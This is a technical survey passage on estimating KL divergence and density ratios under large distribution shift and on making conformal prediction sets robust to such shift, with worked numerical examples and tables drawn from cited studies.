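In the example with means 0 and 10, the correct log ratio is 10(x − 5). Suppose we train a logistic regression on 10,000 points from each distribution. In more than 99 per cent of samples, every training point lies below 5 and every test point above it, so any classifier with log-odds a(x − 5) and positive a classifies all 20,000 points correctly. But the estimated KL divergence is 5a, which is 5 nats for a = 1, 50 for the correct value a = 10 and 100 for a = 20.

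The training loss hardly helps to choose between them. At a = 1 it is already down to 0.011, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. It keeps falling as a grows, so without a penalty the estimate depends on when training stops.

The nearest-neighbour estimator fails in a different way, because the distance to the training points shows that P is small near the test points but not how small. The training points end at about 3.9, so a typical test point is about 6 from the nearest one. The estimate is roughly 11 nats, and ten times as much data would raise it by only about 2 nats.

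Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the "density-chasm problem". In their experiments, it appeared whenever the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. To find the cause, they estimated the ratio between two normal distributions, Q with standard deviation 10^(−6) and P with standard deviation 1, using a model with one unknown parameter. The model could represent the true ratio, and a grid search found the best parameter, which ruled out the model and the optimiser as causes. The estimate from 10,000 points was still far off, and each further equal reduction in the error required multiplying the sample size.

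Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is telescoping, which estimates a chain of easier ratios between intermediate distributions and multiplies them. They construct samples from the intermediate distributions by combining pairs of points, one from each end of the chain. For continuous data, they take weighted sums of the two points, shifting the weight from one to the other along the chain. For discrete data, they replace a growing number of one point's coordinates with the other's. In the example with one unknown parameter, telescoping with 100 points was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. For normal distributions in 320 dimensions, it gave accurate estimates up to 80 nats, while a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats.

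Rhodes and colleagues noticed that the final estimate applies most of these classifiers to points unlike their training data, but did not find this mismatch harmful in their experiments. They suggested that sharing parameters between the classifiers might help them generalise. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, found that the mismatch can be seriously harmful. When they used two well-separated normal distributions and three intermediate ones, each classifier was accurate on the distributions it was trained on but inaccurate on points from P and Q.

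They propose training one classifier on all the distributions at once. In one dimension, the three classes are P, Q and a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution that overlaps with both. The classifier learns a score for each class, and when the classes are the same size, the score for Q minus the score for P estimates log r. The Cauchy points fill the gap between P and Q, where a two-class classifier would have no data. In higher dimensions, the auxiliary points are again weighted sums of points from P and Q. The table gives the average estimates in nats.

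| Dimensions | True KL | Single classifier | Telescoping | One multi-class classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 160 | 40 | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| 160 | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 |
| 320 | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The single classifier's estimates range from 11 to 29 nats, while the true values range from 20 to 356. If such a classifier gives an estimate in the twenties, the true divergence could therefore be almost any larger value. In 160 and 320 dimensions, telescoping was fairly accurate when only the correlations differed, but it greatly underestimated the divergence when the means differed too.

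The one-dimensional experiments used 100,000 points, and the natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5, so an estimate of 203 nats is far above what a distribution-free method could guarantee. The method could produce this estimate because its scores were quadratic functions of the input, and the log ratio of two normal distributions is also quadratic. Srivastava and colleagues also replaced one or both of the normals with Student t distributions or a mixture, for which the quadratic model is wrong, and the estimates were still within about 10 per cent of the true value. They give no error bounds, and they warn that the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the result.

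Bridging is still the usual approach to large divergences, but most recent work replaces the chain with a continuous path. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) argues that paths made from fixed weighted sums still fail if P and Q share almost no support. It uses a random bridge that covers at least as much of the space between them. The one-step method of Chen and colleagues removes much of the computation. Liu still lists the density chasm among the reasons ratio estimates are fragile.

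Bridge distributions between the training and test data cannot add information about P that the training data lack. If the test data include children and the training data include only adults, the KL divergence is infinite, but a neural network trained on the bridge distributions will still return a finite estimate.

### The variance of variational estimates

The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan and Donsker–Varadhan formulas both subtract a term that contains the average of the fitted ratio over the training points. This average is very noisy when the shift is large, even if the fitted ratio is exactly right. With n training points, its variance is the variance of r under P divided by n. The variance of r is the chi-squared divergence, so the error in these KL estimates depends on chi-squared.

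*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) turns this into a bound in terms of KL. Chi-squared equals the average of r under Q, minus 1. That average is at least the exponential of the average of log r, which is exp(KL), so the variance is at least (exp(KL) − 1)/n.

For a KL divergence of 10 nats and 10,000 training points, the standard deviation of the estimate is at least 1.5 nats. Reducing it to 0.1 nats would take at least 2.2 million points. The true standard deviation can be much larger than this lower bound. For normal distributions with means 0 and 3, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats, and the bound with 10,000 points is 0.09 nats. But the chi-squared divergence is about 8,100, so the true standard deviation is about 0.9 nats.

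The errors are also lopsided. For means 0 and 5, the largest of 10,000 training points is usually about 3.8, and values below 3.8 contribute only 12 per cent of the average of r under P. The sample average is therefore usually far below the true value of 1, which makes the estimated divergence too high. Occasionally, the sample contains an extreme point and the estimate is far too low. A few repetitions may include no such sample, which makes the estimate look more stable than it is.

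Song and Ermon measured the errors in a task where KL is known. Each point was a pair of 20-dimensional normal vectors. The two vectors were correlated in Q and independent in P, so KL(Q||P) was the mutual information between them. Song and Ermon compared the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimate with a clipped estimate, which replaces ratios above e with e and ratios below 1/e with 1/e before averaging them over P. Both estimates used batches of 64 points.

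| True KL | Bias, unclipped | Variance, unclipped | Bias, clipped | Variance, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 99.0 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Larger batches would reduce the variances. Clipping worked well here, but the clipped estimate is no longer a lower bound on the true KL divergence, even with unlimited data. Song and Ermon cubed every coordinate of one vector, which leaves the true divergence unchanged, and the bias of the clipped estimate at 10 nats rose from 0.03 to 2.16.

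Another estimator in the same comparison, contrastive predictive coding, has almost no variance, but its estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.2 nats for 64 points. When the true value was 10, its estimates were 5.9 too low on average, and their variance rounded to zero.

The simple classifier estimate averages log r̂ over the test points and does not average r itself, so the estimate has low variance if the ratio is correct. For means 0 and 3 and 1,000 test points, its standard deviation is 0.09 nats. But nothing in the formula corrects a badly scaled ratio, so the estimate's accuracy depends entirely on the classifier's calibration.

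### Comparisons between families of methods

McAllester and Stratos compared four ways of training on the same task, separating correlated from independent pairs of 128-dimensional vectors. Two methods maximised the variational formulas directly, which makes them regressions for the ratio. The third learned the ratio with a Jensen–Shannon objective, which amounts to training a classifier, and put the result into the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan formula. The fourth fitted probability models to the data and subtracted two estimated entropies. Every method trained for 3,000 steps, with 128 pairs per step.

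| Method | True KL 4.1 | True KL 18.4 | True KL 106.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, Donsker–Varadhan | 2.7 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
| Regression, Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan | 2.0 | 9.3 | 50.5 |
| Classifier | 1.5 | 5.6 | 13.4 |
| Probability models, normal | 4.2 | 18.4 | 104.2 |
| Probability models, logistic | 4.1 | 18.4 | 104.2 |

The regressions and the classifier missed a third to two thirds of the divergence even when it was only 4.1 nats. Users can expect larger errors, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every method to get as close as possible to the known answer. They also report that the two regressions were highly unstable, so the table overstates their accuracy.

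The logistic version had the wrong form for these data and did just as well, so the probability models' success was not due only to having the right form. That success may still not carry over to distribution shift. Estimating mutual information involves evaluating each model on the kind of data it was fitted to, whereas estimating KL(Q||P) requires evaluating a model of P on test points, which may lie where there were no training data. The model's errors there can have either sign and can't be detected from the training data.

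Among nonparametric methods, the rank-based estimator of Stein and de Frutos needed less data than a neural network in up to 10 dimensions, but the test used independent coordinates, which suited it. Zhao and Lai's simulations of nearest-neighbour estimates go up to only three dimensions. The experiments with classifiers and bridges mostly start at 40 dimensions and involve larger divergences, so these results can't be used to rank all the methods together. Most of these experiments also use normal distributions, whose log ratio is a quadratic function that a simple model can represent exactly. Errors could be larger on images or text, where the true divergence is usually unknown.

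### Checks a user can run

Randomly splitting the training data into two parts gives two samples from P, so the true divergence between them is zero. An estimate well above zero reveals overfitting or another upward bias. Because this bias depends on the sample sizes, the two parts should be as large as the real training and test samples. Repeating the split many times shows how large an estimate can be when there is no shift.

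McAllester and Stratos ran a similar check on real text. Their estimate was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits after they shuffled the pairs, so the method does not always return large values. The check cannot detect underestimation, since a method that always returned zero would pass. It can also be too lenient when records are related. If the same patient appears in both halves, the halves will resemble each other more than two independent samples would, so the split should be by patient.

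We can create a shift of known size by resampling the training data. Suppose 20 per cent of the training records are from smokers and smoking is one of the inputs. We split 10,000 records into halves and leave one half unchanged. From the other, we keep all 1,000 smokers and a random 667 of the 4,000 non-smokers. Smokers then make up 60 per cent of the resampled half, so r is 3 for smokers and 0.5 for non-smokers. The true KL divergence is 0.6·log 3 + 0.4·log 0.5, or 0.38 nats, and chi-squared is 1.

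An estimate of 0.1 nats would mean that the method misses most of a shift of this kind. A good result is little evidence of how well the method measures other kinds, such as a change in the correlations between inputs. The procedure also cannot test the method on inputs missing from the training data, because it only removes existing records.

A related check uses the real data to test whether an estimate has reached its ceiling. An analyst joins the test points into random pairs, does the same with the training points, and estimates the divergence between the two sets of pairs. If the points are independent, the true KL divergence between the sets of pairs is exactly twice that for single points. Song and Ermon applied this idea to mutual information between images and parts of the same images. With the neural ratio estimators, the estimate came close to doubling only when the visible part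 was very small, and it hardly increased when the visible part was large. A method can pass this test and still be wrong, for example if it always returns half the true value.

Computing the estimate on held-out points, which were not used to fit the ratio, removes the upward bias from overfitting. It does not reveal when the model is too simple to represent the shift, because such a model gives the same low estimate on the fitting points and the held-out points. Another check is whether the fitted ratio averages 1 over held-out training points, but this becomes unreliable for large shifts. If the training and test distributions have means 0 and 5, even the true ratio would usually fail this check with 10,000 points.

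Refitting with different random splits and starting values shows how much the estimate depends on them. If five runs give 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.6 and 0.1 nats, there is little reason to trust any one of them. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee accuracy, because they can all share the same bias. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, the single classifier estimated a true divergence of 100 nats as 29.03, with a spread of only 0.09 over three runs.

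Repeated splits also reuse the same sample, so their spread leaves out part of the sampling error. Bootstrap samples, drawn from the data with replacement, are meant to capture that error, but their duplicates break nearest-neighbour estimates. Neither method can reveal a region that the original sample missed, such as the one with probability 0.0001 in the first example.

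## How does an estimated shift make predictions robust?

Conformal prediction uses an estimated divergence most directly, to determine how much larger a model's prediction sets must be to stay reliable on test data. An estimated density ratio can also weight the validation data, and a divergence can guide the model's training.

### Prediction sets from validation scores

Split conformal prediction starts with a fitted model and n validation points, and gives each point (x, y) a nonconformity score s(x, y). In regression, the score is usually the absolute error of the prediction. In classification, it is often the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label. We choose a threshold t from these scores, and the prediction set for a new input x contains every label y with s(x, y) ≤ t. Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05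 for "fox". The scores are 0.36, 1.39 and 3.00, so a threshold of 2 gives the set {cat, dog}.

We set the threshold t by ranking the validation scores. Suppose we have 99 validation points and want 95 per cent coverage. If the new example also comes from P, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, so we can set t to the 95th smallest validation score. For coverage of 1 − α with n validation points, t is the k-th smallest validation score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This argument assumes nothing about the model or P. A poor model still gets the right coverage, but its prediction sets are large.

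The rank argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the validation points and the test point would not change their joint distribution. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, say this condition is hard to verify and often violated. Even a change in the mix of inputs can violate it and lower coverage, because the guarantee applies only to average coverage. Coverage of 95 per cent could mean 100 per cent for four fifths of patients and 75 per cent for the rest. If the second group grows to half of all patients, coverage falls to 87.5 per cent.

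Cauchois and colleagues built prediction intervals with 95 per cent coverage on the validation data for nine regression datasets, then reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Even slight reweighting often pushed coverage below 95 per cent, sometimes far below. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found that eight supply-chain tasks lost different amounts of coverage under the same shift during the COVID-19 pandemic.

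### The worst case within a radius

Suppose Q is within a chi-squared divergence ρ of P. Cauchois and colleagues calculate the lowest coverage possible under any such Q, and the calculation involves only two outcomes.

Fix a threshold t. Each example is either covered, with a score of at most t, or not covered. Let b be the probability of coverage under P, and z the probability under Q. By the data-processing inequality, recording only whether an example is covered cannot increase the divergence. The chi-squared divergence between the two outcomes, which is

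(z − b)²/b + (z − b)²/(1 − b) = (z − b)²/(b(1 − b)),

is therefore at most ρ. Solving for the smallest z gives the worst-case coverage,

b − √(ρ·b(1 − b)),

or zero if this is negative.

Some Q within the radius reaches this value. Multiplying the probability of every covered example by z/b and of every other example by (1 − z)/(1 − b) gives such a Q. The density ratio then takes only two values, so recording only whether each example is covered preserves the full divergence, which is exactly ρ. For 95 per cent coverage and ρ = 1, this Q lowers coverage to 73.2 per cent, making failures about five times as common.

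The formula depends on b and ρ but not on the shape of the score distribution, so the robust threshold is an ordinary quantile of the validation scores, taken at a level higher than 1 − α. That level is the b for which b − √(ρ·b(1 − b)) equals 1 − α. The same two-outcome argument applies to other f-divergences, and a binary search finds the level if there is no closed formula. *Robust Validation* prints its closed formula with 2ρ in place of ρ, next to f(t) = (t − 1)². The 2ρ is correct for the halved chi-squared divergence but not for the average of (r − 1)², which is the divergence this f defines.

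### A radius that is too small or too large

The next table gives the quantile level for a target of 95 per cent and the smallest number of validation points the method can work with. The last three columns give the lowest possible coverage when validation data is plentiful and the true divergence differs from the chosen radius.

| Chosen radius | Quantile level | Fewest validation points | True divergence 0.01 | True divergence 0.1 | True divergence 1 |
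|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 95.0% | 19 | 92.8% | 88.1% | 73.2% |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 30 | 95.0% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| 0.1 | 98.6% | 74 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 438 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |

Estimated divergences are often too low, but a radius smaller than the true divergence still raises the guaranteed coverage. If the true divergence is 1, a radius of 0.1 raises it from 73.2 to 87.1 per cent.

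A large radius widens prediction intervals more when the score distribution has heavier tails. If a regression model's errors are normal, a radius of 1 makes the intervals 56 per cent wider than they would be without correction. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, the intervals become about three times as wide. With fewer than 438 validation points, even the largest score is too low a threshold, so the prediction set must contain every possible label.

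Near that limit, the threshold also depends on very few points. When t is the k-th smallest of n validation scores, Cauchois and colleagues' guarantee has k/(n + 1) in place of b. With 1,000 validation points and a radius of 1, the 998th smallest score guarantees 94.2 per cent and the 999th guarantees 95.3. A 95 per cent guarantee therefore requires setting the threshold at the second-largest score, which a single mislabelled validation point could move a long way.

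The choice of divergence can matter more than the size of the radius. In the earlier example, P and Q are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1. If the score is x itself, coverage falls from 95 to 74 per cent without correction. Each divergence between P and Q gives a different worst case when used as the radius.

| Radius | Worst-case coverage without correction | Fewest validation points for 95% |
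|---|---|---|
| chi-squared, 1.72 | 66% | about 725 |
| KL, 0.5 | 62% | about 1.2 million |
| total variation, 0.383 | 57% | impossible |

The KL radius is so hard to protect against because it allows 5 per cent of the test data to be a kind of case that occurs less than once in a million under P. A total variation of 0.383 allows 38.3 per cent of the test data to be cases that P never produces, which no validation score can protect against. An analyst who has estimated only the KL divergence cannot avoid the problem by converting that estimate to chi-squared, because KL sets a lower limit on chi-squared but no upper limit.

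All three radii are also more cautious than this shift requires. A quantile level of 99.6 per cent would restore 95 per cent coverage, while the chi-squared radius requires 99.86 per cent. A radius limits how far Q is from P, but not in which direction. If the mean had moved to −1 instead, every divergence would have been the same, but the uncorrected coverage would have risen to 99.6 per cent.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

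Under covariate shift, the estimated density ratio r(x) does contain the direction of the shift. Weighted conformal prediction uses this ratio to weight the validation scores so that they resemble test scores. Ai and Ren (2024) credit the method to Tibshirani and colleagues in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*. Each validation point i gets a weight of r(Xᵢ). The new input x gets a weight of r(x) and an infinite score, because its label is unknown. We divide all the weights by their sum, then set the threshold at the smallest score for which the total weight of the scores up to and including it reaches 1 − α.

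Suppose half of a clinic's validation patients are older, and 80 per cent of its test patients are. The density ratio is then 1.6 for older patients and 0.4 for younger ones, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.36. Suppose the model's prediction sets miss the true outcome for 9 per cent of older patients and 1 per cent of younger ones. Coverage is then 95 per cent on the validation data but 92.6 per cent on the test data. Weighted conformal prediction raises the threshold just enough to restore 95 per cent coverage. A method that uses only the divergence, ρ = 0.36, must allow for coverage as low as 81.9 per cent, so it sets the threshold at the 99.4 per cent quantile of the validation scores.

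Reweighting works only if the density ratio is accurate and the distribution of Y given X has not changed. It also reduces the effective amount of validation data. With n points, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average over n/(1 + chi-squared) points, so the chi-squared divergence indicates whether reweighting is practical. For unit-variance normal distributions, 10,000 validation points give the precision of about 3,700 if the means differ by 1, and of about one if they differ by 3.

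### Reweighting the inputs and guarding against the rest

Ai and Ren combine the two approaches. Unlabelled test data reveal only the shift in X, so their method reweights the validation scores for that shift and then uses the higher quantile level of Cauchois and colleagues to protect against changes in Y given X. It reduces to weighted conformal prediction when the radius is zero and to the method of Cauchois and colleagues when the weights are equal.

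In the clinic example, suppose the distribution of Y given X may also change by a chi-squared divergence of up to 0.01 for each patient. The combined method uses the 96.8 per cent quantile of the weighted scores. A single radius covering both changes would have to be about 0.37, which requires the 99.5 per cent quantile. Ai and Ren report that their method was more efficient than existing ones in simulations and in three applications to real data.

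Ai and Ren assume that the divergence between the two distributions of Y is at most the radius ρ at almost every x, whereas DetectShift estimates conditional divergences averaged over x. In the influenza example, the average KL(Y|X) of 0.095 nats combines 0.19 for patients with a fever and 0.05 for those without, so a radius of 0.095 would be too small for the patients with a fever.

In practice, the weights come from a classifier and contain errors. Ai and Ren prove that the coverage lost is at most

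½ · g′ · (the average under P of |r̂ − r|),

where r̂ is the estimated ratio, rescaled to average 1 under P. The factor g′ is the slope of the worst-case coverage as a function of b, taken at the chosen quantile level. If the average error is 0.1 and ρ is zero, g′ is 1 and the loss is at most 5 percentage points. For a target of 95 per cent and a chi-squared radius of 0.1, g′ is 2.3 and the limit rises to nearly 12 points. Protection against changes in Y given X therefore makes the guarantee more sensitive to errors in the ratio for X.

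The ratio is hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, so Ai and Ren propose a corrected version of the method for this case. It also estimates the quantiles of the prediction error at each input, and the loss of coverage then depends on the product of the two estimation errors. The loss can therefore be small when both errors are moderate, or when one estimate is fairly poor but the other is very good.

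### Training against the worst case

Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only its prediction sets. Distributionally robust optimisation uses the radius earlier, during training. Instead of minimising the average loss under P, it minimises the highest average loss under any Q within ρ of P. For chi-squared, this worst-case loss is

average loss + √(ρ · variance of the loss),

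provided that the worst-case Q does not need negative probabilities. If the loss is 1 for an uncovered example and 0 for a covered one, its variance is b(1 − b), and this is the earlier formula for worst-case coverage.

The radius ρ can change which model looks best. Suppose one model has an average loss of 1.0 with a variance of 4, and another has an average loss of 1.2 with a variance of 1. The worst-case losses are 1.2 and 1.3 for ρ = 0.01, but 1.63 and 1.52 for ρ = 0.1. The second model becomes preferable once ρ exceeds 0.04, because its losses vary less between examples.

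Distributionally robust optimisation can also allow for the randomness of the training sample when there is no shift. A radius of 2.7/n around the sample adds 1.645 standard errors to the average loss, which gives the usual upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the true average. With 10,000 training points, the radius is 0.00027. The chi-squared divergence of 1.72 in the normal example is more than 6,000 times as large, and collecting more training data does not reduce it. A radius chosen to cover sampling noise therefore gives hardly any protection against a real shift.

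Cauchois and colleagues object that robustly trained models are often conservative, appear to sacrifice accuracy, and may still fail under natural shifts. One reason is that the worst-case Q gives extra weight to any examples with a high loss, including mislabelled ones, whether or not such examples become more common. Cauchois and colleagues therefore prefer to leave the model unchanged and make its uncertainty estimates robust. A wrong radius can still make the prediction sets too large, but it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

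### Test data unlike any training data

A chi-squared or KL ball around the training distribution P excludes any test distribution with cases absent from P, even if the change is harmless. For example, if a sensor rounds every reading to a whole number and a new sensor adds 0.1 to each, the old and new readings have no values in common.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different distance, which has two parameters. The set of allowed test distributions contains every Q that we can obtain from P by moving each point by at most ε and then moving a share ρ of the probability anywhere. The first step describes small changes to every case, such as noise in an image, and the second describes large changes to a few cases. When ε = 0, the set contains every Q within total variation distance ρ of P.

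Applied to the scores, this gives a simple threshold. Moving every score up by ε raises every quantile by ε. Moving a share ρ of the probability from low scores to very high ones turns the 1 − α quantile into the 1 − α + ρ quantile. The robust threshold is therefore

the (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the scores + ε.

Suppose again that a model was trained only on adults and 1 per cent of the test data are children. With ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0, the method uses the 96 per cent quantile for a target of 95 per cent, and coverage is guaranteed even if the model fails for every child. The guarantee requires ρ to be smaller than α, here 0.05, because no finite threshold can guarantee 95 per cent coverage if more than 5 per cent of cases may be completely new.

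If moving an example changes its score by at most k times the distance moved, an ε for the data becomes kε for the scores. Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimates of k from data were too large to be useful, because they reflect the steepest part of the score function rather than the region where most data lie. They used k = 2 instead, which was enough in their experiments but has no guarantee.

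In those experiments, Aolaritei and colleagues added random noise to MNIST and ImageNet images and mislabelled 1 to 5 per cent of them. The target was 90 per cent coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the new method and the chi-squared method both maintained it. The two methods' prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the new method's were much smaller on MNIST. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers set ρ and ε from the changes they had made but had to tune the chi-squared radius by trial. Coverage was so sensitive to that radius that they could not be sure of finding the smallest adequate one.

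The iWildCam dataset contains a natural shift. Its wildlife photographs, taken by automatic cameras, cover 182 classes, and the test photographs come from cameras at new locations, where the background, lighting and mix of animals differ. Aolaritei and colleagues measured coverage for a grid of parameter pairs, with ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02. Several pairs reached 90 per cent coverage, and the best of them gave prediction sets of about 7 classes. Suitable parameters therefore exist for this shift, but finding them required the test labels.

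An early version of the paper left automatic estimation of ε and ρ to future work. If some labelled test data are available, the definition suggests a method. For a chosen ε, as many test scores as possible are matched with validation scores at most ε away, and ρ is the share left unmatched. If the validation scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the test scores are 1.3, 2.2, 3.4, 4.1 and 9, then with ε = 0.5 four of the five match and ρ is 0.2. With ε = 4, all of them match and ρ is 0. Each ε has its own ρ, and one can choose the pair that gives the lowest threshold. A very small ε does not work, because even two samples from the same continuous distribution have no values in common, so ρ would be 1.

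### A radius from a few test trajectories

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, estimate a radius for a vehicle that must avoid moving obstacles. The vehicle predicts where each obstacle will go, and conformal prediction puts a region around each prediction. The planner chooses a path that avoids these regions. If obstacles start to move differently, regions based on old data may be too small.

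The method first tries to reduce the shift, then uses a radius for what remains. It assumes the vehicle can observe a quantity that describes its surroundings, such as traffic density. A diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, learns how the prediction errors depend on this quantity. During driving, the model generates artificial errors for the current conditions, which are used in place of the old validation scores. The radius then only has to cover the difference between the artificial scores and the real ones.

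Rahaman and colleagues estimate this difference in two ways. If a few real trajectories from the current conditions are available, they use an algorithm by Aolaritei and colleagues to measure the distance between the scores of these trajectories and the artificial scores. This is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the case ρ = 0, so the radius is the ε that the method adds to the threshold. The second way is to bound the distance using the diffusion model's error on a small set of held-out data. This bound applies to the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages over all points and can be much smaller than the ∞-Wasserstein distance, so substituting it needs further justification. For conditions with no real data, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar known conditions.

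They tested the method in a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles. Across ten environments, the obstacles headed for increasingly different goals. They trained the diffusion model on five of these environments and aimed for 90 per cent coverage. When the vehicle planned its whole path at the start, regions from a single fixed dataset led to frequent collisions, and artificial scores without a radius still led to some. With either estimate of the radius, coverage met the target in all ten environments and the vehicle almost never collided. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even where coverage was below the target.

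A single number described the differences among all ten environments, and four of the five that the diffusion model had not seen lay between ones it had seen. A few trajectories also give weak evidence about the ∞-Wasserstein distance, because it depends on the most extreme scores. If one trajectory in a hundred is far less predictable than the others, a sample of ten will contain none of these about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimated radius will then be too small.

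## How much shift should one expect before any test data arrive?

Without test data, the radius must be estimated from variation within the validation data. Cauchois and colleagues reason that future data may concentrate on any sizeable part of the present data. They therefore raise the threshold for prediction sets until coverage reaches the target even on the part where the model does worst. They then calculate the radius that would give that threshold.

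### Protecting the worst-covered part

If the validation data mix several groups of patients, and the prediction sets contain the true label for 95 per cent of each group, the sets will also contain it for 95 per cent of any future mixture of these groups. Cauchois and colleagues expect rare groups to have the highest nonconformity scores, because training minimises the average error and rare groups contribute little to it.

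Usually nobody has divided the data into groups, so the method searches for regions of the input space instead. Each region R represents a possible future in which all inputs fall in R and the distribution of Y given X stays the same. The worst-subset coverage is the lowest coverage in any region of a chosen shape that contains at least a fraction δ of the data. The minimum size is needed because a region around a single uncovered example would have zero coverage.

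The main shape is the slab, the space between two parallel planes. For a direction v, a slab contains the inputs x for which v·x lies between two limits. If v·x is age, for example, a slab is an age range. Other options are balls and half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a plane.

Finding the worst slab in one direction is easy. Suppose nine validation points, sorted by v·x, have the scores

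2, 1, 5, 3, 6, 4, 8, 7, 9.

The target coverage is two thirds and δ is one third, so a slab must contain at least three neighbouring points of the nine. An ordinary threshold of 6 covers six of the nine points but none of the last three. A threshold of 7 covers one of those three, and 8 covers two, which meets the target. Every other slab also meets the target at 8, so that is the threshold.

To turn this threshold into a radius, let b be the share of all validation points that it covers, here 8/9. The worst-case coverage formula for the chi-squared divergence, solved for the radius, gives

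ρ = (b − (1 − α))² / (b(1 − b)),

where 1 − α is the target. In the example, ρ is (8/9 − 6/9)² divided by 8/81, which is 0.5. If all scores are distinct, as they are here, robust conformal prediction with this radius gives exactly the same prediction sets as the threshold itself. The conversion therefore does not change the predictions, but it adds a second guarantee. Apart from sampling error, the sets also keep their coverage under any other shift with a chi-squared divergence of up to 0.5, including a concept shift.

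### Three ways to choose a direction

Finding the worst slab over all directions is a non-convex problem that quickly becomes intractable as the number of inputs grows. Cauchois and colleagues add that protecting every direction may be too strict in practice, and they propose three procedures that examine only some directions.

**Sampling** draws k random directions, usually with every direction equally likely. Each direction has a lowest threshold at which its worst slab reaches the target coverage. The procedure picks a threshold high enough for most of the directions, such as 95 per cent.

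The worst direction can be among the 5 per cent left unprotected. With many inputs this is likely if the model fails along only one direction, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to it. The squared cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one averages 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, so with 2,000 inputs a typical cosine is about 0.02. Slabs in these nearly perpendicular directions contain almost the same mix of easy and hard cases as the whole dataset.

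**Regression** estimates one harmful direction, the one in which the nonconformity scores rise fastest. It splits the validation data in two and fits the scores in the first part as a linear function of the inputs. The fitted coefficients give the direction. It then uses the second part to compute the threshold for the worst region in that direction. Unlike density-ratio regression, it needs no test inputs.

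**Classification** changes only the first step. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a plane, is trained to distinguish the higher half of the scores from the lower half. The direction perpendicular to the plane replaces the regression coefficients. A few enormous scores can dominate a least-squares fit but have little effect on this classifier. But a 95 per cent threshold depends on the highest scores, and the classifier treats those the same as scores just above the median. If 10 per cent of older patients have very high scores and the rest have the same scores as younger patients, the difference will hardly affect the classifier.

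For n validation points, d inputs and k directions, the running time is of order k·n·d for sampling and n·d·min(n, d) for the other two procedures. Cauchois and colleagues found sampling slower in their experiments, but the comparison depends on k. With 5,000 points, 10 inputs and 5,000 directions, sampling takes about 500 times as many operations as regression. With 2,000 inputs and 1,000 directions, it takes about half as many. These figures ignore constant factors.

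### What the theorems assume

The theorem for sampling requires the regions to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the regions can divide in every possible way. This limits how closely a region can fit random variation in a sample. For slabs, the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of input variables.

Under this condition, the share of protected directions approaches the chosen share as k grows, with an error of order 1/√k. In the protected directions, coverage in the worst slab falls short of the target by at most a constant times

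√(VC dimension · log n / (δn)).

If the constant were 1 and the VC dimension 10, this limit would be 23 percentage points for 5,000 validation points and δ = 1/3. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 4.6 million validation points. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure works with enough data, but guarantees little at ordinary sample sizes. A second part of the theorem limits how overcautious the procedure can be. If the scores have a continuous distribution and 5 per cent of directions are left unprotected, the worst coverage is not much above the target in at least about 5 per cent of directions.

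Regression needs the stronger assumption that a single direction is the worst at every threshold. Moving further in this direction must make high scores more likely, and no other half-space with at least as much data may have higher scores. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this holds for heteroskedastic regression with normally distributed inputs if the spread of the noise increases in one direction and the model predicts the mean correctly.

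Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in the top third of the data along some direction and 1 elsewhere, and the score is the absolute error. The ordinary 95 per cent threshold is 2.93, which covers 99.7 per cent of the lower two thirds but only 86 per cent of the top third. A threshold of 3.92 is needed to cover 95 per cent of the top third. It makes every interval 34 per cent wider and covers 98.3 per cent of all validation points. That coverage corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.067.

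Least squares finds the worst direction if the inputs are also rotationally symmetric after a suitable linear transformation, as normal inputs are. The worst coverage over all sufficiently large half-spaces then approaches the target as the validation set grows, though the theorem gives no rate for this convergence. The theorem also assumes that the score function converges and that the scores and inputs have continuous distributions.

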